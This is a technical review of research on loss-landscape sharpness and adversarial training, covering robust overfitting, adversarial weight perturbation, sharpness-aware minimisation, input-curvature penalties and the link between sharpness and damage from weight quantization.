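Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020), in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training*, illustrate the problem with a model that has one weight θ and one training input, x = 1. The loss is log(1 + e^(θx)), which falls as θ becomes more negative. An attacker can move x by up to ε. The worst input is 1 + ε if θ is positive and 1 − ε if θ is negative, so the adversarial example jumps by 2ε when θ crosses zero, and the slope of the robust loss jumps too:

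| Budget ε | Slope just below θ = 0 | Slope just above θ = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.1 |

At ε = 1.2, the loss is lowest at θ = 0, where the model ignores its input. Liu and colleagues proved that for any linear classifier, zero weights become optimal once the perturbation budget is large enough. Some of their deep networks also got stuck giving the same answer for every input.

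For general networks, they showed that the gradients of R at two sets of weights differ by at most

A‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + 2εB,

where A limits how fast the ordinary weight gradient changes with the weights, and B how fast it changes with the input. The second term does not shrink as θ₁ approaches θ₂, so the bound allows the gradient to jump. In their CIFAR-10 runs, the gradient was almost zero at the end of ordinary training, but with adversarial training it stayed well above zero and was larger for larger budgets. Raising the budget gradually from zero to 8/255 helped somewhat, reducing a ResNet-18's robust error from 57.3% to 55.7% under an adaptive form of PGD.

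Kanai, Yamada and colleagues (2021), in *Smoothness Analysis of Adversarial Training*, objected that this bound ignores how the adversarial examples depend on the weights. If the worst input moves at most C times as far as the weights do, the bound becomes (A + CB)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖, which rules out jumps.

For a linear classifier, how the worst-case perturbation responds to a change in the weights depends on how its size is limited. If its total length is limited to ε, it points against the weights and rotates smoothly with them. If each pixel's change is limited to ε separately, pixel i moves by ε against the sign of weight i, and jumps by 2ε when that sign flips. Changing the weights from (1, 0.01) to (1, −0.01) moves the adversarial example by about 0.02ε under the first limit and by 2ε under the second.

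Kanai and colleagues extended part of this to deep networks, but only when the attack follows one local maximum as the weights change. If the attack switches to a different maximum, it can still cause a jump under either budget. They also found that when the worst input lies strictly inside the budget, the gradient changes at a rate of at most A + B²/c, where c is the smallest downward curvature of the loss over the input at that point. Flattening the input-loss surface reduces c and so raises this bound, which they suggest may be why adversarial training is hard. But the gradient may change more slowly than the bound allows, and flattening the surface could also reduce B.

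### Does a larger budget make the minimum sharper?

Yamada, Kanai and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Training Makes Weight Loss Landscape Sharper in Logistic Regression*, derived a direct link between budget and sharpness for a linear model with two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1. The ordinary loss is log(1 + exp(−y w·x)). An attacker who can make a change of length r reduces y w·x by at most r‖w‖, so the robust loss is

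log(1 + exp(−y w·x + r‖w‖)).

The new term r‖w‖ forms a cone when plotted over the weights. It has no curvature along w and a curvature of r/‖w‖ in every perpendicular direction. At the minimum that Yamada and colleagues consider, the Hessian's eigenvalues are 0 and r/(2‖w‖), so sharpness is proportional to the budget r when ‖w‖ is fixed.

The theorem makes the very strong assumption that the gradient is zero on each training example separately. This requires every image to have a length of exactly r, so the attack can reduce each image to zeros and leave the classifier with a probability of one half for each class. A useful robust classifier would not be at such a point. But the mechanism is more general than the theorem, because the cone also contributes curvature at other weights, in proportion to the probability of the wrong class under attack.

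Experiments show the same trend. Yamada and colleagues trained linear models to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and the three largest eigenvalues rose almost linearly with the budget. Random noise of the same size sharpened the surface much less. Liu and colleagues found that the top 20 eigenvalues for ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 all increased with the budget. Moving the weights in a random direction barely changed the adversarial examples, but moving them along the steepest direction changed the examples a lot and quickly raised the robust error.

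These results do not all use the same Hessian. The one in the proof by Yamada and colleagues accounts for how the attack changes as the weights change. Calculating that Hessian for a deep network takes a great deal of computation, so most experiments hold the adversarial images fixed while measuring curvature. At the minimum in the proof, every attacked image consists of zeros, so if those images were held fixed, the loss would not depend on the weights and the measured curvature would be zero.

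### Robust overfitting

In robust overfitting, the robust loss keeps falling on the training images while it rises on the test images. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* reports a typical case, a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes with a budget of 8/255. It ended with 84% robust accuracy on the training images and 43% on the test images. Its robust test accuracy had peaked at pass 103, soon after a tenfold cut in the learning rate. The network resists strong attacks on its training images, unlike in catastrophic overfitting, but much of that resistance does not carry over to new images.

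The gap tends to grow with the perturbation budget. When Yamada and colleagues trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10, the gap was 5.1 percentage points with no attack, 12.8 at a budget of 8/255 and 22.0 at 16/255.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele found in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima* (2021) that the robust test loss can rise to about 4, above the 2.3 that comes from assigning equal probability to ten classes. Much of the excess came from images the network got wrong even without an attack, but the robust loss also rose on images it classified correctly.

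Flatness might reduce this gap because the robust loss surface is slightly different for test images than for training images. Suppose the model has one weight and both surfaces are parabolas with a minimum value of zero, but the test minimum is 0.2 to the right. At the training minimum, the test loss is 2 if the curvature is 100 and 0.08 if the curvature is 4.

*Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* plotted the robust loss over the weights during training, using filter-normalised directions and making new adversarial examples at every plotted point. The surface was flat until robust test accuracy peaked, then became sharper as the gap between robust training and test accuracy grew. According to the paper, Prabhu and colleagues and Yu and colleagues missed this link between sharpness and the gap because they reused adversarial examples made for the network at the centre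 of the plot. An attack made for one set of weights is weaker against another, so reusing examples makes the surface look flatter than it is.

### Measuring the flatness of the robust loss

Stutz and colleagues replaced visual judgements with two measures. The average-case measure is

mean over ν of [max L(θ + ν, x + δ, y)] − max L(θ, x + δ, y),

averaged over test images, where both maxima are over δ within the budget. The weight change ν is random, and its length in each layer is at most half the length of that layer's weights. The worst-case measure replaces the mean over ν with a maximum and searches for the worst ν and δ together. It allows far smaller weight changes, at most 0.075% of each layer's length. In both measures the attack adapts to the changed weights, and subtracting the second term removes the effect of the starting loss. Higher values mean a sharper minimum.

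Scaling the limit to each layer makes the measures independent of the size of the weights. The largest Hessian eigenvalue, however, depends on it. When Stutz and colleagues doubled one network's weights, the eigenvalue fell from 1,990 to 505, and when they halved the original weights, it rose to 7,936. Neither change affected robustness. Across their networks, the eigenvalue did not correlate with robustness, contrary to what Yao and colleagues concluded in 2018.

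They trained ResNet-18s on CIFAR-10 with many variants of adversarial training, seven of which are shown in the next table. Robust error is the share of images misclassified under AutoAttack at 8/255. The last column shows results when training is stopped early, at a point chosen using a small set of held-out images. TRADES penalises differences between the predictions for an image and its altered version, AutoAugment alters the training images automatically, and Entropy-SGD averages over nearby weights. Label smoothing gives the wrong classes a small share of the target probability.

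| Variant | Robust test error | Robust training error | Average-case sharpness | Worst-case sharpness | Robust test error, stopped early |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra unlabelled images | 48.9% | 43.2% | 0.32 | 1.20 | 48.9% |
| AutoAugment | 54.0% | 47.9% | 0.49 | 0.69 | 53.5% |
| Adversarial weight perturbation | 54.3% | 43.1% | 0.35 | 2.68 | 53.6% |
| TRADES | 56.7% | 15.8% | 0.57 | 2.25 | 53.4% |
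| Entropy-SGD | 58.6% | 46.1% | 0.28 | 1.80 | 56.9% |
| Label smoothing | 61.2% | 8.0% | 0.65 | 2.72 | 54.0% |
| Standard adversarial training | 62.8% | 10.7% | 1.21 | 6.48 | 54.6% |

Across all the models Stutz and colleagues studied, average-case sharpness had a correlation of 0.85 with the robust test loss (0.87 by rank), while worst-case sharpness had a correlation of only 0.54. Both measures rose with the robust test loss as standard adversarial training began to overfit. Average-case sharpness also predicted robustness on new images when they measured it on the training images.

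However, the correlation is with the robust loss, which can fall without the network making fewer errors. When the robust loss is above 2.3, most reductions only make the network less confident in answers that are still wrong. Label smoothing, for example, roughly halved average-case sharpness but reduced robust error by just 1.6 points.

Early stopping also removes much of the difference between variants. With early stopping, standard adversarial training has a lower error than Entropy-SGD, although Entropy-SGD had the flattest minimum in the table at the end of training. Stopping early leaves standard adversarial training at a flatter point, which fits the idea that flatness helps. But the final ranking also depends on how well each variant fits its training images.

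### Perturbing the weights as well as the images

Correlations like these cannot show whether flattening the robust loss would help. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization* tested this by adding a second attack, on the weights, to the training objective:

minimise over θ the maximum of R(θ + v) over weight changes v,

where the change to each layer can be at most a fraction γ of that layer's length. Each image gets its own change δ, but all the images in a batch share the same v. For each batch, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) takes three steps:

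1. Start with v = 0 and make adversarial images with ten PGD steps against the current network.
2. Hold those images fixed and take one step on v in the direction that raises their average loss fastest. Shrink the change to any layer that exceeds its limit.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at θ + v on the same images, then apply the update to the original weights: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + v).

The method adds about 8% to training time. With γ = 0.01, it raised a ResNet-18's final robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD from 44.4% to 54.7%. The gain was smaller at the best point of each run, from 52.8% to 55.4% with γ = 0.005. The next table gives the best accuracies of larger networks under AutoAttack at 8/255, also with γ = 0.005. MART gives extra weight to misclassified images, and RST uses additional unlabelled images.

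| Base method | Without AWP | With AWP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART | 51.10% | 54.23% |
| Pre-training on other data | 54.92% | 57.39% |
| RST | 59.53% | 60.05% |

Random weight changes had to be as large as the weights themselves to flatten the surface as much as AWP did with changes of 0.5%, and changes that large badly reduced robust accuracy even on the training images. Too much AWP also reduced robust accuracy. At γ = 0.02, the surface was flattest and the gap between training and test robust accuracy was smallest, but both accuracies fell.

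*Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training* (2022) found the same decline and concluded that AWP helps mainly by suppressing robust overfitting. The ResNet-18 results support this, since the gain was about four times as large at the end of training as at the best point. The paper suggests that when weight changes are large, resisting them takes up capacity that the network would otherwise use to resist attacks on its inputs.

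The 60.05% in the table was a leading result in 2020 but is now well below the best. *Auto-ART* lists 66.10% under the same attack and budget for a larger network from 2021, and CodeSOTA's *Adversarial Robustness*, a page of benchmark results, lists 71.1% for a larger network from 2023. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a still larger network by Bartoldson and colleagues first on the RobustBench leaderboard, so its robust accuracy should be at least 71.1%. The increase since 2020 cannot be credited to flatter minima alone, because the networks also grew.

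### Large steps and falling sharpness

The step size of the weight updates also affects sharpness. On a parabola, gradient descent with step size η diverges if the curvature exceeds 2/η. In ordinary training with gradient descent on the whole dataset, the largest curvature typically rises to about 2/η and then hovers there. Researchers call this the edge of stability.

Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, adversarially trained four kinds of network on CIFAR-10, including a ResNet and a vision transformer. They reported that sharpness rose at first, as in ordinary training, but then oscillated and drifted down to well below 2/η. This happened whether they limited the perturbation per pixel or by its total length. Small random changes to the images at each update did not have this effect, so the changing training data alone cannot explain it.

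Feng and Paudice analysed a small model, f(x) = b(a + x), with two weights, a and b, and one training input, x = 0, whose target is 0. Without an attack, the model fits perfectly whenever ab = 0. Gradient descent from their chosen starting points ends with a = 0 and b large, at a curvature close to 2/η, where η is the step size. If an attacker can move x by up to c, that point is no longer a minimum, because the output can reach bc. Only b = 0 then gives zero loss, and the curvature there is (|a| + c)². They proved that, for small steps and under mild conditions, training with the attack ends at a curvature of at most a constant times η + c², which is far below 2/η when η and c are small.

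They also showed how kinks in the robust loss can obstruct training. For a linear classifier with a per-pixel budget c, the robust loss contains the term c times the sum of the absolute weights, which has a kink wherever a weight is zero. They constructed a single training image with one large value and a huge number of values smaller than the budget. The best weights for the small values are zero, but updates of a fixed size keep overshooting it. For any number of updates, they could construct an image on which the loss was still high at the end, whatever the step size.

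The falling sharpness does not contradict the results of Liu and colleagues, who compared networks trained with different budgets rather than following one run over time. It also need not conflict with the rise in sharpness during robust overfitting, because the experiments differed. Feng and Paudice used a constant step size, the squared loss and the whole dataset for each update. The two studies of robust overfitting used cross-entropy and small batches, and overfitting began after the learning rate was cut. Feng and Paudice also held the adversarial images fixed when measuring curvature, whereas Stutz and colleagues let the attack adapt.

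### Why flatness alone does not create robustness

A network's robust loss on test images equals its robust loss on training images plus the gap between the two. The evidence that flatness helps mainly concerns the gap. Among the training methods compared in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, early stopping gave the flattest surface and the smallest gap, but not the highest robust test accuracy. Training had stopped when robust accuracy on the training images was about 60%, about 20 points below where it ended in a full run.

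An ordinarily trained network is an extreme case because its robust accuracy can be zero even on its training images. Szegedy and colleagues fooled an MNIST network on every one of its training images, so its robust accuracy could not be any lower on new images, and there was no accuracy gap for a flatter loss surface to close.

The flatness of the ordinary loss is also a separate quantity, because it is calculated without an attack. Stutz and colleagues state that it cannot be expected to correlate with robustness. They tested several methods that flatten the ordinary loss, including Entropy-SGD, but combined each one with adversarial training. The gains from these methods could therefore come from preserving robustness that the adversarial examples had already produced.

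## Does penalising sharpness make a network robust?

Correlations between sharpness and robustness can reverse from one training recipe to another, so a more direct test is to penalise sharpness during training and see whether robustness improves. Some researchers penalise the rise in loss when the weights change, and others penalise the rise when the image changes. Only the first penalty tests the claim about sharp minima. The second penalises a lack of robustness almost directly, so it can improve robustness whether or not the minimum is flat.

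### How SAM flattens the loss over the weights

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in 2020, minimises the largest loss within a radius ρ of the current weights θ. Each update has two steps:

1. Compute the gradient g of the loss on a batch, and move the weights a distance ρ uphill, to θ + ρg/‖g‖.
2. Compute the gradient at that point, then apply it as an update to the original weights θ.

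Sharpness-aware minimisation needs two gradient computations per step instead of one, so training takes about twice as long. Adversarial weight perturbation is a similar method that uses adversarial images.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius*, expand the loss at the shifted weights as

L̄(θ) + ρ‖g‖ + ½ρ²c,

where c is the curvature along g. They argue that the gradient term dominates for most of training, so SAM mainly penalises slope. In the long bowl from earlier, with loss ½(100a² + b²) and ρ = 0.1, the gradient term is 1 at a = 0.1 and the curvature term is 0.5. At a = 0.01 the gradient term falls to 0.1 and the curvature term stays at 0.5. Curvature therefore matters most near the end of training.

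### The argument from robust features

In *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2024) start from the symmetry between weights and inputs that Ma and Ying used. They argue that a network that tolerates changes to one may also tolerate changes to the other. They propose that SAM makes a network rely more on robust features, which still predict the class after small perturbations to the input.

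They illustrate this with a linear classifier and labels y of 1 or −1. One robust feature equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of n weak features is Gaussian with variance 1 and a small mean of ηy, so an attacker who can shift them all by more than η can reverse what they indicate on average. The classifier gives a weight w to the robust feature and 1 to each weak one. Ordinary training gives

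w* = log(p/(1 − p)) / (2η).

Adversarial training with a budget ε below η replaces η with η − ε in the formula for the weight. For SAM, which here perturbs only w, by up to ρ, the paper's estimate of the weight is about w*(1 + 2ρ²/3). With p = 0.9 and η = 0.1, the weight is 11.0 under ordinary training, 22.0 under adversarial training with ε = 0.05, and an estimated 12.8 under SAM with ρ = 0.5.

However, the proof omits a factor of 1/(2n) from an exponent. Restoring it changes the relative increase in w from 2ρ²/3 to ρ²/(3n), so with 100 weak features, SAM raises w by less than 0.1%. This increase is too small for the model to explain a large gain in robustness.

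### Small budgets and large ones

Zhang and colleagues measured large gains. They trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD), with SAM at ρ = 0.4, and with adversarial training at 8/255. Accuracy on unaltered images was 94.5% with SGD, 94.7% with SAM and 84.5% with adversarial training. All their attacks on these networks used very small budgets, but two related studies used larger ones. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* (Wei, Zhu and Zhang, 2023), an earlier version of the same work, included attacks at 2/255. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested a ResNet-50 at up to 8/255, with SAM at ρ = 0.3.

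| Study and attack | Budget | SGD | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, 10-step PGD | 1/255 per pixel value | 37.9% | 56.4% | 81.8% |
| Zhang and colleagues, AutoAttack | 32/255 in total length | 31.7% | 51.8% | 79.5% |
| Wei and colleagues, 10-step PGD | 2/255 per pixel value | 8.9% | 15.6% | 78.4% |
| Crawford and colleagues, 100-step PGD | 1/255 per pixel value | 66.5% | 79.1% | not given |
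| Crawford and colleagues, 100-step PGD | 3/255 per pixel value | 3.7% | 7.5% | 83.2% |
| Crawford and colleagues, 100-step PGD | 5/255 per pixel value | 0.7% | 0.7% | 78.8% |
| Crawford and colleagues, 100-step PGD | 8/255 per pixel value | 0.7% | 0.6% | 61.6% |

Penalising sharpness makes a network more robust to small perturbations, even under a strong attack, but the gain disappears for larger ones. Under AutoAttack the difference was still 20 percentage points, so masked gradients are an unlikely explanation. But the total length of the perturbation, 32/255, is only about a fourteenth of the distance an image moves when every value changes by 8/255. The gain had vanished by 5/255, even though Crawford and colleagues aimed each attack at a particular wrong class, which is harder than causing any error. Similarly, *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a comparison of many image classifiers, reports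 that AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy.

The benefit can also be expressed as a distance. In the experiments by Wei and colleagues, the SGD network's accuracy fell from 39.6% at a perturbation size of 1/255 to 8.9% at 2/255. The SAM network's accuracy at 2/255 was 15.6%, a level the SGD network probably reached between 1.6/255 and 1.8/255. SAM therefore increased the perturbation needed to reduce accuracy to 15.6% by less than half a pixel step.

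The size of the gain also depends on the baseline. In Zhang and colleagues' most prominent comparison, on CIFAR-100, robust accuracy rises from 3.4% to 25.4%, but the lower figure is for the Adam optimiser, and SGD reached 11.4%. On CIFAR-10, Adam reached 13.9% under AutoAttack, and switching from Adam to SGD gained 18 points, almost as much as switching from SGD to SAM.

The gain also varied with the network and the kind of change. For a wider residual network, SAM raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 39.6% to 42.0%. On images with common corruptions, SAM at ρ = 0.3 was slightly less accurate than SGD (32.6% compared with 34.9%). For a language model that classified film reviews, SAM lowered the success rates of two word-substitution attacks, one from 22.7% to 17.1% and the other from 84.1% to 74.5%.

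Zhang and colleagues recommend SAM where accuracy on unaltered images matters most, because adversarial training usually reduces it. But adversarial training with very small changes to the images can avoid most of that loss. When Wei and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network this way, with changes of at most 16/255 in total length, its clean accuracy was 94.5%, compared with 94.6% for ordinary training. Its robust accuracy at 2/255 was 61.7%, four times SAM's. On CIFAR-100, the same training lowered clean accuracy by about two points, whereas SAM raised it by nearly two. SAM also needs far less computation than training with ten-step attacks.

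### Did SAM produce more robust features?

Crawford and colleagues tested the robust-feature explanation directly. They distinguished adversarial examples that exploit fragile but predictive features of the data from "adversarial bugs", which exploit quirks of one trained network. Networks trained from different random starting weights tend to learn similar features, so an example that exploits a feature in one network should also affect the others, while a bug should not.

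For each attacked network, they trained four others in the same way and averaged their outputs. They measured how much this average changed between the original image and the adversarial one, then divided that change by the typical difference between unaltered images of the two classes. A value near 0 indicates a bug, and a value near 1 means the other networks respond as they would to a real change of class.

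At 1/255, 64.3% of the successful adversarial examples against the SGD network scored below 0.1, compared with 27.8% for SAM. Together with the robust accuracies, these percentages imply that bugs fooled the SGD network on roughly 21% of all images and the SAM network on about 6%. Other errors were no rarer with SAM, at roughly 15% compared with 12% for SGD, so by this estimate the whole gain came from removing bugs.

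They then measured the smallest perturbation that altered the features enough to fool each network. It averaged 0.013 per pixel value, or about 3/255, for both SGD and SAM, and 0.051 for adversarial training. SAM's features were therefore no more robust than SGD's, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues proposed. This would also explain why the gain disappears near 5/255, since an attacker allowed changes that large can usually manipulate the features and doesn't need a bug. The split between bugs and features depends on how well four other networks represent the features of the data, and Crawford and colleagues expect examples to fall on a spectrum between the two kinds.

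Neither study shows that flatter minima caused the gain. Both compared training methods without holding other properties fixed, and Mason-Williams and colleagues found that SAM can end at a sharper minimum than ordinary training does. SAM could instead help by reducing the slope of the output with respect to the input. MacDonald and colleagues observed a smaller slope alongside lower sharpness.

Wang and colleagues measured the sharpness of the minima reached by SAM and by their variant of it. The variant fixes the expected first-order rise in loss at σ by setting the radius to σ/‖g‖, where g is the gradient, so it moves the weights further when the gradient is small. On CIFAR-100 it reached a flatter minimum than SAM, by both the largest Hessian eigenvalue and the trace. Its robust accuracy at 1/255 was 29.9% on CIFAR-100, compared with 27.5% for SAM, and 57.9% on CIFAR-10, compared with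 55.5%. The variant also generally improved clean accuracy, by 1.3 points for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, so flatness was not the only difference.

### Flattening the loss over the inputs

The simplest input penalty adds a multiple of ‖∇ₓL‖², the squared length of the input gradient, to the training loss. Besides the usual weight gradients, training must then compute the gradient for the image and differentiate it with respect to the weights, which requires a second backward pass. The penalty controls the slope only at the image itself, which is why the slope penalty that Yu and colleagues tested in 2018 helped much more against perturbations of 3/255 than against those of 9/255.

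Curvature regularisation (CURE) tries to keep the slope from changing nearby. *The Dark Side* (2022), a paper on attacks against machine learning in chip design, gives the penalty as

‖∇ₓL(x + hz) − ∇ₓL(x)‖²,

where z points along the gradient and h is a small step. For small h, this is about h²‖Hz‖², where H is the Hessian over the input, so CURE penalises curvature without computing the full Hessian. In the earlier two-pixel example, the difference between the gradients at the image and at the corner where FGSM lands has a squared length of 2. The method needs input gradients at two points per image, plus a backward pass through both, but no repeated search for an adversarial example.

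*Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), which introduced CURE, reports robustness comparable to adversarial training with less computation. It calls the result somewhat surprising, because earlier work had attributed adversarial examples to networks being too linear. The two findings are compatible. A perfectly linear loss has a CURE penalty of zero however steep it is, but ordinary training tends to make both the loss and its slope small at the training images. If the surface is also nearly linear, the loss stays low for some distance around those images.

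CURE changes input curvature directly, so its results are better evidence than a correlation. However, its penalty cannot distinguish low curvature from high confidence, because scaling up the logits also brings the penalty close to zero around confidently classified images.

Local linearity regularisation (LLR) searches the whole budget for the change δ at which a straight-line prediction of the loss is most wrong. In *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019), the training loss for one image is

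L(x) + λ·|L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ·∇ₓL(x)| + μ·|δ·∇ₓL(x)|,

where λ and μ are constants. The second term is the error of the straight-line prediction, and the third is the rise that the slope predicts. In the two-pixel example, the prediction is off by 1 at the corner (1, 1) and the slope predicts a rise of 0.8. Together they give the true rise of 1.8. LLR still has to search for δ by gradient steps, but it needs far fewer than adversarial training does. Because it penalises slope and non-linearity together, a gain from the full method cannot show which of them mattered.

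These methods are now mainly of historical interest, but later ones combine the same idea with one-step adversarial training. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* compared two of them with ten-step PGD training on CIFAR-10. FGSM-GA, from 2020, penalises differences in direction between the input gradients at an image and at a random point nearby. It reached 45.8% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 after 3.0 hours of training. ELLE-A, a linearity penalty from 2024 that needs less computation, reached 43.5% in 1.0 hour. Ten-step PGD training was faster than FGSM-GA and more robust, reaching 48.3% in 2.3 hours.

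### Two recent methods

The quadratic upper bound replaces the adversarial loss with a formula that can't be smaller. Cross-entropy is convex in the logits, and its curvature with respect to them never exceeds ½. If an attack changes the logits by d, the loss on the altered image is therefore at most

L(x) + d·(p − y) + ¼‖d‖²,

where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. Suppose there are two classes, the correct one has a probability of 0.9, and the attack lowers its logit by 1 and raises the other by 1. The three terms are 0.105, 0.2 and 0.5. The bound is therefore 0.81, and the true loss after the attack is 0.60.

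Minimising the bound penalises any large change in the logits, even one that has not yet caused an error. It does not require differentiating an input gradient, because p − y is available without another backward pass. The extra computation lengthened ten-step PGD training from 2.34 to 2.64 hours. The next table gives CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 with perturbations of up to 8/255. FGSM-CKPT tries several step sizes along the FGSM direction, and FGSM-RS starts its single step from a random point.

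| Base method | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy with bound | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM-CKPT | 90.0% | 87.6% | 37.2% | 41.5% |
| N-FGSM | 81.2% | 80.8% | 45.2% | 47.0% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.5% | 80.2% | 48.3% | 49.9% |
| FGSM-RS | 84.3% | 71.1% | 43.3% | 38.5% |

The bound applies only to the perturbation the training attack finds, not to the worst one within the budget. *Quadratic Upper Bound for Boosting Robustness* attributes the FGSM-RS result to poor adversarial examples, which may cause the new loss to smooth the wrong regions.

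The largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian, averaged over 1,000 test images, was generally smaller in networks trained with the bound. The paper calls the flatter surface a likely cause of the gain but does not isolate its effect. Limiting changes in the logits may also make the network less confident, and most of the networks in the table lost clean accuracy. A version that gradually returned to the usual adversarial loss avoided this drop with ten-step PGD, reaching 82.8% clean accuracy and 49.0% accuracy under AutoAttack.

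The other method changes the activation function σ, which each unit applies to its input. In *Why the Maximum Second Derivative of Activations Matters for Adversarial Robustness*, Yu, Su and Zhu (2026) used three kinds of adversarial training on networks with smooth activation functions whose maximum second derivative they could adjust. One family of these functions is x/(1 + e^(−αx)), whose second derivative peaks at α/2. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was highest when the peak was between 4 and 10, for two architectures and both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With a peak of 7, a ResNet-18 reached 54.8% on CIFAR-10, compared with 51.4% for ReLU, whose kink has unlimited curvature, and 48.1% for Swish, whose peak is 0.5.

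They explain this through the weight Hessian. For the squared loss and one hidden layer, the curvature with respect to a first-layer weight is

(uσ′(z)x)² + (f − y)·uσ″(z)x²,

where z is the unit's input, x the input that the weight multiplies, u the unit's outgoing weight, and f − y the error in the output. A sharper bend can increase the second term, but that term vanishes when the network fits the data exactly. Yu, Su and Zhu argue that errors remain large enough during adversarial training for it to matter. At the other extreme, they think too gentle a bend makes the network nearly linear and limits what it can learn.

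To support this, they measured the Hessian's diagonal entries, which were smallest, on average, in the same range of 4 to 10. But they measured networks trained without attacks, so the results do not show that the robust networks had flatter minima. Clean accuracy also differed, at 87.2% for the best smooth function and 85.2% for ReLU, and each setting had only one training run. The bend also affects the curvature over the inputs, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two surfaces.

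### A test that would isolate flatness

A fair test would use networks with the same architecture, training data and optimiser, trained with different penalties on sharpness over the weights. Researchers would then compare pairs that agree in three respects:

- **Clean accuracy.** Otherwise, a network might keep more correct answers under attack simply because it started with more. Researchers can match this only by training many networks and selecting pairs.
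- **Confidence.** Multiplying each network's logits by a suitable constant can equalise average confidence on the same held-out images, which removes a false source of flatness.
- **Weight norms.** In many networks, rescaling neighbouring layers can equalise these without changing the output. An invariant measure such as adaptive sharpness serves a similar purpose.

The networks in each matched pair should still differ in sharpness, and testing them with AutoAttack at several budgets would show whether the flatter one is more robust. The SGD and SAM networks of Zhang and colleagues are closely matched in clean accuracy, differing by only 0.2 points. Their robust accuracies differed by 20 points at the small budget, so better clean accuracy cannot explain that gain.

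Even a perfectly matched pair would leave some doubt about whether flatness itself improves robustness. A sharpness penalty can improve robustness only by changing the function the network computes, and it might do so for reasons unrelated to flatness, such as adding noise to training. Replacing SAM's uphill step with a random step of the same length would help test this, because a random step adds noise but mostly misses the steep directions.

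## How much damage do small changes to the weights do?

Sharpness penalties do little against ordinary attacks on images, but they directly limit the damage from changes to the weights. Such changes are common after training. Developers round a model's weights to fewer bits to save memory, faulty hardware corrupts single weights, and further training changes all the weights. Each of these changes can harm a model even if nobody tampers with its inputs.

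Near a minimum, a small change v to the weights raises the average loss by about ½vᵀHv, where H is the Hessian over the weights. Different changes depend on different parts of H:

| Change to the weights | What predicts the damage |
|---|---|
| Random noise | The trace |
| Rounding to fewer bits | The trace, if the rounding errors are independent |
| A hardware fault in one weight | The curvature for that weight if the change is small, and no local measure if it is large |
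| Further training | The curvature along the direction of training, times the squared distance |
| Worst-case change | The largest eigenvalue, within a small radius |

In the long bowl from earlier, with loss ½(100a² + b²), a change of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 along a and 0.005 along b. In a random direction the average rise is 0.25.

Some random noise in a network's weights does almost no damage. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) describes adding noise to the weights of language models with 30 to 100 million parameters. When the noise was less than about 2% of each weight matrix's norm, its effect was no larger than the variation between random seeds.

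### Rounding to fewer bits

A 4-bit weight can take 16 values. If these are evenly spaced from −1 to 1, the gap s between them is 2/15, and rounding moves a weight by at most s/2. If the rounding errors are independent and uniformly distributed, each has a variance of s²/12, so the expected rise in loss is s²/24 times the trace of the Hessian. A 3-bit weight can take eight values, so s is 2/7 and the predicted rise is 4.6 times as large.

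Practical methods set the range separately for small groups of weights, and some use sample text to choose rounded values that barely change each layer's output. The errors are then no longer independent, so the trace is a less reliable guide. *HeRo-Q* (2026) describes cases where the total rounding error is small but the loss rises substantially, because part of the error lies along high-curvature directions.

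Catalan-Tatjer, Ajroldi and Geiping (2025), in *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness*, measured rounding damage throughout the training of six families of open language models, with up to 32 billion weights. In the 3-billion-weight SmolLM3, the relative rise in loss from 4-bit rounding stayed fairly steady for most of training, while the learning rate was constant, then grew sharply as the learning rate fell. The loss before rounding was also falling then, so the model was improving as it became more sensitive to rounding.

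To check whether the amount of training data was responsible, they trained a model with 160 million weights and lowered the learning rate at several points between 10 and 100 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Rounding the weights ended up doing similar damage each time. The trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian both rose abruptly when the learning rate fell, and the trace changed in almost the same way as the rounding damage. Models trained with higher learning rates had flatter minima and were damaged less by rounding, even though it moved their weights further.

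Learning rates affect more than curvature, so an explicit sharpness penalty is a better test of curvature's effect. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, trained a model with 60 million weights on 24 billion tokens. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised the loss by 0.14 after training with AdamW, a standard optimiser, and by 0.08 after training with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). They also applied SAM to a fully pre-trained model with a billion weights, for a final 50 billion tokens. This made the drop in benchmark performance after rounding 40% smaller.

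Other gains from sharpness-aware training have been much smaller. *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) reports that rounding a 70-million-weight model to 4 bits raised its perplexity (the exponential of the average loss per token) by 11.12% with AdamW and by about 10.4% with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM). Sharpness-aware training gave no benefit when the base optimiser was SGD.

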